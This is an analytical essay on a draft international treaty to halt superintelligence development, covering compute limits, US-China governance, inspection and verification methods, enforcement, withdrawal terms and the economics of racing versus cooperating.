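Under the draft treaty, any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared building that is open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Members would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and let inspectors follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely.

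By comparison, the American rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies starts at about 750 H100s. The draft's memory limit, 1,280 gigabytes, would also apply to some people who only want to run a model. Kimi K3 needs more memory than that even when compressed, so a company in Bangalore that runs its own copy to be independent of Beijing and Washington would have to put the machine in a facility that reports to both.

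The draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Work on narrow uses such as drug discovery could continue. Each member would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

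The drafters estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track. But they admit that a search for a different kind of AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers. The restrictions would also raise legal problems in the United States. The drafters' precedent is the 1946 Atomic Energy Act, which treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret by default, even if a private citizen had worked it out. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule is compatible with free speech.

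### Why two countries would run it

Scher and colleagues start with the United States and China because no halt would last without both. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up. The two would therefore have to bring in nearly every other country, offering access to chips to those that joined and imposing sanctions on those that refused.

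The United States and China would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body would run the inspections and could adjust the limits, but either country could veto its decisions. The two could also amend the treaty without the other members' consent.

No body now has the power to license training runs, and the treaty would create one. For most countries, though, the approval would hardly be multilateral. A French laboratory that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need both an American and a Chinese signature. The drafters reply that the arrangement reflects where power lies, and that a treaty two governments can amend will keep up with the technology better than one that needs the agreement of two hundred. They are probably right about speed, but having the two dominant states decide together does little to answer the complaint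 that most people have no say over a technology that affects them.

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines to make them, to countries outside the treaty, though those countries could still rent monitored computing power from members. Taiwan could accept inspection of its chip factories through a separate arrangement, as it does for its nuclear plants.

The drafters do not expect governments to accept all of this at once, and they outline several stages. The early ones are joint declarations and secure channels between officials, much like what the United States and China agreed to in September 2026. The two countries would then confidentially disclose their data centres and give notice of large training runs. Neither has publicly offered to do so.

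### If one of the two proceeds anyway

Suppose American intelligence finds signs of a forbidden training run in China. The United States would complain, and China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The United States could then request a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. If the Executive Council approved the visit by consensus, China would have to let the inspectors in within 24 hours. But China sits on the Council, and the draft treaty makes no exception for a member under suspicion, so China could block both the inspection and a finding that it had broken the treaty.

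This looks like a serious mistake. The drafters cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model for these inspections, but it does the reverse. Its challenge inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop them, and the accused state has no vote.

Washington could rely only on its own intelligence and on what the draft calls "Protective Actions". These would allow any member with credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty to sabotage the project, seize chips or bomb a data centre. Unless time was short, the member would first have to try milder measures such as sanctions. It would also have to publish a statement of what it was attacking and when it would stop. The Council would review the action only afterwards, and the United States or China could block a verdict against itself.

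Members would also promise not to retaliate against a measured attack of this kind. Neither founding government seems likely to keep that promise after missiles have landed on its territory, so between the two of them the treaty would depend on much the same threat as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It would still improve on a threat alone, because both sides would know where the large clusters were and would have agreed on the limit. But it would not strengthen the legal case for an attack, because the UN Charter takes precedence over other treaties and a country outside the agreement would never have consented to be attacked under it.

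### Leaving the treaty

A member could withdraw on the same grounds as under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but with twelve months' notice instead of six. During that year, it would have to surrender or destroy its large chip clusters and its chip-making machines. After leaving, it could still face protective action.

These terms are meant to stop a state from building data centres lawfully and then starting a forbidden training run the day it leaves the treaty. But a government that had decided to race would be very unlikely to give up its chips first, so the clause mostly gives the other states a clear warning and a year to respond.

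The drafters mention stronger options that they left out. Each government could hold a switch that would permanently disable the other's data centres, or new chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing the chips' licences. Either option would make withdrawal nearly pointless, but it would also let a rival shut down a country's AI services in a crisis unrelated to superintelligence.

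### What inspectors would have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that computers did the work their owners declared, that this work followed the rules, that the declared computers did no other large-scale work, and that no large clusters are hidden elsewhere. A state that means to cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst. If they would catch 95% of false declarations but only 40% of hidden clusters, it would hide a cluster and face a 40% chance of being caught.

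To guard against this, Baker and his co-authors propose six layers of verification, each meant to cover all four tasks by itself.

| Layer | What it observes | How a state could evade it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the code, data and models used | Hacking the chips or tampering with them | Early versions exist, probably too weak against a state |
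| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Encrypting the data, or working where the tap cannot see | Needs research, and new hardware for the best versions |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | Faking results, or hiding a run in the margin of error | Needs research and large-scale installation |
| Whistleblowers | What employees know | Using a small, loyal, closely watched team | Could start now |
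| Interviews | Inconsistencies in employees' accounts | Lying convincingly | Could start now |
| National intelligence | Communications, computer networks, human sources | Counter-intelligence | Already in use |

The security features inside a chip would give the most detailed picture of how it is used. A chip with "secure boot" starts only with approved basic software, and that software could make it sign a record of every job it runs. A related feature, confidential computing, lets a program use two parties' encrypted data without showing either party the other's. Inspectors could then test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer their test questions. Britain's AI Security Institute has already piloted confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software. But a government with something to hide would have a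 reason to break the chip's security, which a company volunteering for a trial does not. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security component that had a high security certification. If H100 chips had to be replaced because of a design flaw, replacing four million of them would cost about $120 billion.

Network taps and sensors avoid this problem by monitoring chips from outside. Sensors would be combined with re-running parts of the training. A developer hands over its training code, data and a series of saved copies of the model. Inspectors choose random stretches of the training, load the copy saved at the start of each, repeat the declared steps and check that the result roughly matches the next saved copy. Power meters show whether the data centre did more work than the developer declared.

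Random checks work well against large lies. If 5% of the stretches of a training record are false and inspectors repeat 50 stretches chosen at random, they have a 92% chance of including at least one false stretch (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If only 1% are false, the chance falls to 39%. These figures assume that repeating a false stretch always exposes it, but researchers have found ways to fake a training record that need further tests to catch.

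The three methods that rely on people are cheaper and have a long history. Large AI projects involve many potential whistleblowers. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Anyone trying to tamper with chips or sensors also needs accomplices, so whistleblowers make the technical layers harder to evade. But one small, well-guarded team could defeat all three methods at once, and such a team becomes more practical as AI does more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues therefore say it is unclear how reliable these methods are.

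### What could start now

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that most verification methods need years of research, but that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could visit a data centre today, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. This would confirm where the chips are, but not what they are being used for.

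Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by sending it messages and timing the replies. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key, but anyone who extracted that key could answer from somewhere else.

Slowing the connections between chips is a promising way to control what they do. During training, chips constantly exchange large corrections to the model, whereas a chip that answers a user's question sends out only a little text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of 128 chips but only very slow ones to the outside. The groups could then serve users but could not easily combine for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

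However, it would not be enough for the MIRI draft. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 128 H100s working alone would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months. To enforce that limit through cabling alone, inspectors would have to make the groups much smaller, which would also make it harder to run the biggest permitted models.

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee is a more ambitious idea. It is a secure processor fitted beside an AI chip inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared job, or stop the chip from connecting to others. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. A year later Scher and his MIRI colleagues had seen little progress on chip security mechanisms, and still thought good ones were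 two to five years away.

### How size affects detection

Using more chips lets a state break a limit faster but makes the site easier for others to find. The table assumes that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its top speed on 16-bit numbers. The last column gives the stage, counted from the day the treaty takes effect, at which Scher and colleagues expect authorities to be monitoring clusters of that size.

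| H100 chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Under monitoring by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 10 months | 79 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 5 years | 495 years | Year 2 |

The drafters estimate that sixteen chips would need only two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, because they assume more efficient use of the chip and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. By either estimate, a cluster small enough to escape registration is too slow to be a practical way of breaking the limit.

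The large clusters are easy to find, but they could exceed the limit before inspectors arrive. A state has 24 hours to admit challenge inspectors, and in that time 100,000 H100s could do 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the limit. Visits after a complaint would therefore come too late, so these sites need continuous monitoring. Because the limit is low, a state that crossed 10²⁴ FLOP on the first day would still need four more weeks to reach 10²⁶, which would give other states time to respond.

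Compliance is hardest to check in the middle of the table. A thousand chips can break the limit in a month, and the drafters say it is unclear how easily anyone could find a cluster of that size. Baker and his co-authors designed their six layers for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and they accept errors that would matter a great deal at this scale. If sensors in a data centre with 100,000 chips account for 99% of its activity, the missing 1% equals the activity of a thousand chips, enough for a forbidden run every month.

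The draft also sets a deadline that honest governments might miss. Members must register every covered cluster within 120 days, but the drafters expect the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips to take two years. Between those dates, it would be hard to tell whether an unregistered cluster had been overlooked or deliberately hidden.

### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

The drafters use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only 10²⁴ in a little over four years. A project that needs 10,000 H100s now would need about 14 in six years, which is below the size that members must register. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly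 two years of progress.

Governments could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary computers. This is why the draft restricts research. If the restrictions slowed algorithmic improvement from a factor of 3 each year to a factor of 1.3, the hundredfold fall would take almost eighteen years instead of four. But research is much harder to monitor than chips, since a better algorithm can fit in a short document. Monitoring chips would therefore become less effective over time unless the research restrictions also worked.

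Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit can hold indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models, so that governments can build defences before the same abilities become cheap. This aim is more modest than stopping superintelligence for decades, and the available methods look better suited to it. But it depends on defences against the new abilities being possible, which the treaty's drafters doubt.

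### Whether fast detection makes an agreement stable

Supporters of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees argue that fast verification would make an agreement more stable. If the other parties learned of a breach within weeks, they could resume their own work, so the violator would gain only a small lead and have little reason to cheat. Signing would also be easier because each side would have less to fear from a rival's cheating.

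The argument works if progress is steady. Suppose each month of lead is worth 5 to a state and the whole agreement is worth 20. The state then gains from cheating only if its lead exceeds four months. If the others need a month to detect the breach and another to restart, the lead is two months, worth 10, and the state complies. If detection takes six months, the lead is seven months, worth 35, and the state cheats.

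Automated research could change this calculation. If the cheat's new model helps it work three times as fast, each month of lead may be worth 15, and even the two-month lead 30. Fast verification would then deter cheating only if the others acted before the new model was ready. A Council veto or a dispute over ambiguous data could easily delay them beyond that point.

The argument also assumes that the others want to race and can start quickly. To restart within a month, they would need to keep their research teams together and their largest clusters ready for training, and these preparations would help everyone reach superintelligence sooner. A government that signed because it feared extinction would increase the danger by racing in response. Under MIRI's draft, such a government is meant to stop the cheating instead, so fast detection is useful for that treaty only if it leaves enough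 time to intervene.

### Hidden sites and chips already sold

Critics say that a determined state would hide its data centre, which would be harder with a large site than a small one. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 70 megawatts for the chips alone, and satellites can detect its power lines and waste heat. The drafters think that intelligence agencies could probably also find sites with around 10,000 chips, and they suggest visiting aluminium smelters, whose power use could disguise a data centre. Sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, no more than some home chargers for electric cars.

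A state could also spread the work over many small sites, or build underground or underwater, where satellites are of little use. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track the chips themselves, starting at the few factories that can make the best ones.

The chips already sold would also have to be tracked down. The drafters estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 of them, working together, could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. Sales records, interviews with repair shops and offers to buy old chips would help recover some of them, but not the ones a government had deliberately put aside. The problem should shrink with time, because AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years. But better algorithms would let old chips do more, so these chips would lose their importance only if the research restrictions held.

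### Inspection as espionage

Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors analyse sensitive material on a small, separate cluster, to keep them from stealing a developer's secrets. The inspecting side would supply and operate the computers so that it could trust the results. The host would control the building, search people as they left and block radio signals, so that little more than a verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant" could get out. Nobody has yet shown that two hostile governments would both trust this arrangement.

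The MIRI draft protects secrets less well, although it limits challenge inspections to twenty a year in each country, lets the host reject individual inspectors and forbids inspectors to take data away. A developer training a medium-sized model would have to show the technical body all its code and data, and hand over copies of the model on request. The technical body would pass everything it received to the United States and China. Japanese or French companies would have good reason to fear that their secrets would reach two competitors this way. A rule that limited the technical body to reporting whether a training run complied would meet much of this objection, although Washington and Beijing might then trust its reports less.

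### Abuse of enforcement

A powerful state might use the treaty as an excuse to attack a country it disliked. The draft requires protective actions to be necessary and proportionate, and forbids those aimed at territory, resources or a change of government. But it also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. That presumption would apply to a university in a country outside the treaty that trained a chemistry model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even though DeepSeek-V3 took more compute than that. The state most likely to attack would be one of the two that could veto any later criticism of its actions. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement carried out through the chips. Requiring the same approval for bombing would be a better safeguard than a later review, but in a dispute between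 the two founding states, it would give the accused state a veto.

Governments could also misuse the system at home, since it would give them lists of AI researchers and control over large computers. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence. Anyone who shares their forecast has reason to accept this trade-off, but someone who expects slower progress would be accepting certain surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that may never happen.

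### Whether racing is safer than trusting a rival

The most common argument against any such treaty is that the other side will cheat. If one state holds back and its rival does not, the rival may gain a decisive advantage, so building superintelligence first seems safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply in *Against racing to AGI* that a race leaves less time for safety research and makes nuclear war more likely. They add that the winner might not be able to dominate the others anyway, and that cooperation could bring most of the same benefits at much lower risk.

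An example with invented numbers shows where the two sides differ. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to a state, losing it is worth −50, and the two outcomes are equally likely. A catastrophe is worth −1,000. An agreement that both states keep is worth 20 and carries no risk. If the rival cheats successfully, the state loses the race, and the rival's project is as likely to end in catastrophe as an open race would be.

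| Chance of catastrophe | Value of racing | Agreement, 20% chance of successful cheating | Agreement, 50% chance of successful cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.8 | 4.1 | −19.8 |
| 5% | −26.3 | −3.5 | −38.8 |
| 10% | −77.5 | −13 | −62.5 |

If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement is better than racing even when the rival has a 50% chance of getting away with cheating. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, racing is better unless verification brings the chance of successful cheating below about 7%. A government that thinks AI is mostly harmless therefore needs far better verification before it signs than one that fears AI. Trump's favourable view of AI would give him reason to demand nearly perfect inspection, and the hardware that might provide it is still years away.
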